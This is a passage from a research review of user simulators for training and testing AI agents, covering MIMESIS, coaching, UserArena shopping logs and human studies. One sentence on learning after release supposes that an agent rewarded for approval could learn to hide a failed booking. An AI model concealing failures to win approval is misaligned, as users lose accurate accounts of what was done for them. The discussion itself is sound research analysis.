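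They also tried to improve role-play, measuring the results on WildBench, a set of real requests with a checklist for each. Starting from real opening messages and adding personas such as "be impatient" raised the share of checklist items satisfied from 53.6% to 57.7%, still below the 61.5% for the fine-tuned simulator. Using a larger role-playing model did not clearly help. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised its share to 64.8%, probably because a larger model learns more of how people write.

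The advantage was largest in creative writing and absent in mathematics and coding. Booking dinner falls somewhere between these tasks, because the agent has to find out what the user wants and also operate the app correctly. Suh and colleagues didn't test tool use.

### MIMESIS trains a more difficult user

Phan and colleagues built the user simulator MIMESIS specifically to train agents that use tools and hold conversations. They first trained a model on 21.2 million examples to predict what people write next. They then added 2,155 conversations in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply, from which the simulator learned to write a private thought before each message.

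The researchers also identified 13 difficult user behaviours in those conversations, such as judging answers by unstated standards, adding requirements late, and refusing to answer a clarifying question. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the simulator for showing an assigned behaviour naturally and at a sensible moment. A third of the practice scenarios assigned no difficult behaviour, so that the simulator wouldn't always be difficult.

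They then froze the simulator and trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with it in five of UserRL's environments. A further method, coaching, uses the simulator's private thoughts. After each conversation, a coach model reads the thought and the user's next message, and writes a note on how the agent could have replied better. Training compares the probability of each word the agent wrote with and without the note, and gives the word a weight of

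$$g = \sigma\bigl(\beta[\log p_{\text{with note}} - \log p_{\text{without note}}]\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 5. If the note raises a word's probability from 20% to 30%, the weight is about 0.88. If the note lowers it from 20% to 10%, the weight is about 0.03. An extra loss then reinforces the heavily weighted words. The agent never sees the notes while it is talking to a user.

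Phan and colleagues tested the agents with nine other models playing the user. The agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the user averaged 26.10, the one trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.54, and coaching raised this to 31.09. The agents ranked in the same order with all nine models. However, the MIMESIS agent without coaching scored from 27.21 to 31.10 depending on which model played the user, a range slightly larger than its average gain over the GPT-5.5 version.

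Three of the eight environments played no part in training. With the simulator Ditto-8B as the user, the results there were as follows:

| Environment | Untrained | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | MIMESIS and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntentionGym (score) | 1.84 | 1.75 | 2.06 | 2.01 |
| TelepathyGym (success) | 46.3% | 58.5% | 56.1% | 61.0% |
| SearchGym (success) | 30.4% | 45.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% |

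IntentionGym, which tests whether agents clarify vague requests, is the most relevant benchmark. Training with GPT-5.5 made the agent slightly worse on it than no training, while training with MIMESIS improved the agent. On TelepathyGym, the trained agents differ by only one or two tasks out of 41.

All of these users were simulated, so the results show that the agent adapts to unfamiliar models, but people may differ from all nine. The evidence that MIMESIS resembles people is mixed. Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent's success rate on τ-bench was above 82% when leading models played the user, against 63.6% with real users, and that MIMESIS came much closer to the human figure. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If the number comes from their study, part of the gap may reflect a stronger agent, and a simulator that reproduces 63.6%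 with GPT-5.5 could be harder to serve than real people.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ranked MIMESIS last of six simulators on 351 real sessions of building apps, designs and documents. It scored 51 out of 100 overall, while the winner, one of their own simulators, scored 70. MIMESIS reproduced the general pattern of users' behaviour well but was poor at keeping to an individual's goals and at ranking agents. It was at a disadvantage because it received only a goal and the agent's messages, while the winner could also inspect the files the agent had produced.

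### Testing the tests

Rankings of simulators depend on measures that can miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately gave simulators ten faults, such as favouring one agent, approving broken work or pursuing another goal. Of four existing sets of measures, two detected six of the faults and one detected five. The fourth, the behavioural part of the index from the 451-person study, compares average behaviour across many conversations and detected none.

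The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, but this is weaker evidence because they designed the measures and the faults together. A fault counted as detected if it lowered the average score. Their best measure for judging individual conversations was much weaker. When set to reject 95% of the faulty conversations, it also rejected 90% of the normal simulated ones.

A developer choosing between agents will find it more useful to check whether a simulator ranks them correctly. The best simulator on this measure put 30 of 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users' reactions did, compared with 26 for the simulator that ranked first overall.

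### UserArena and real shopping

*USERARENA* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests user simulators against 64,729 recorded shopping sessions from 11,010 people on a large Asian e-commerce platform. Its environment rebuilds the shop's pages, so a simulated shopper can open products that the real one did not open. The paper scores the simulator's next action against the recording, and also lets the simulator shop freely and compares its overall behaviour with that of real shoppers.

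They then used the simulators to predict the result of an experiment that the platform had already run on its customers. The experiment compared two ways of ranking products and measured the change in how often people clicked. The best simulator, trained with the researchers' own method, predicted 71% of the real change. GPT-6-Sol predicted 158% of it, and an untrained 2-billion-parameter model predicted almost no change.

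How often a simulator matched recorded actions was a poor guide to how well it predicted the real effect. The best simulator chose the shopper's exact next action 32.0% of the time and a rival, Customer-R1, did so 31.1% of the time, yet Customer-R1 predicted only 0.19 of that effect. This single experiment measured clicks on recommendations, so it is weak evidence about whether a simulator can predict a user's satisfaction with, for example, a dinner. It does show that having a simulator predict how people respond to a change, and then checking the prediction, is a good way to test it.

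### Logs, human studies and learning after release

Using logs of real use costs little once a company has them, and they record what people do with their own money. Because the logs are private, Zhao and colleagues removed identifying information, rebuilt the screens instead of releasing real screenshots, and prohibited attempts to identify anyone. Logs over-represent a service's existing customers and can't show how someone would have answered a question they weren't asked, so they are most useful for training and checking simulators.

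Small human studies can answer that question, but they cost more per conversation than simulations. Reliably detecting a rise in success from 60% to 70% takes about 350 conversations per agent, or roughly 55 hours of participants' time at the pace of the retail study. That is practical for a final check but not for training. Zhou, Sun and colleagues sensibly recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The main bias in human studies is that participants often play a role, so the outcome doesn't affect them as it would a real user.

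An agent could also keep learning after release from people with real goals. The developer wouldn't need to recruit anyone, but the agent's mistakes would cost users money, and the developer would need permission to learn from private conversations. Dissatisfied users may leave without explaining why, and an agent rewarded for approval could learn to hide a failed booking. Learning after release is probably safest when it only updates a memory the user can edit. Both Suh et al. and Phan et al. stop training before they test their agents, so neither study shows how well learning after release would work.

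### Which claims have human evidence?

| Claim about training | Evidence from people | Evidence from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A simulator based on real conversations produces a better assistant | 283 people preferred it on writing tasks | Better results with several simulators |
| Training with a simulated user makes a coding agent more pleasant to work with | PPP's 33 programmers rated it higher, though it solved about as many problems | Better scores for following preferences |
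| Rewarding only task success makes an agent neglect how users want to be asked | None | PPP's comparison of rewards |
| Agents learn a general skill of asking questions | None for UserRL | Small gains in environments kept out of training |
| Training with MIMESIS prepares an agent for unfamiliar users | None | Better scores with nine other models |

The first two rows show that what agents learn from simulated users can carry over to real ones. But the evidence on which rewards and simulators work best for software agents comes almost entirely from simulation. The most useful missing experiment would be to repeat the 283-person study with agents that book, buy and cancel things, and have people judge the results.
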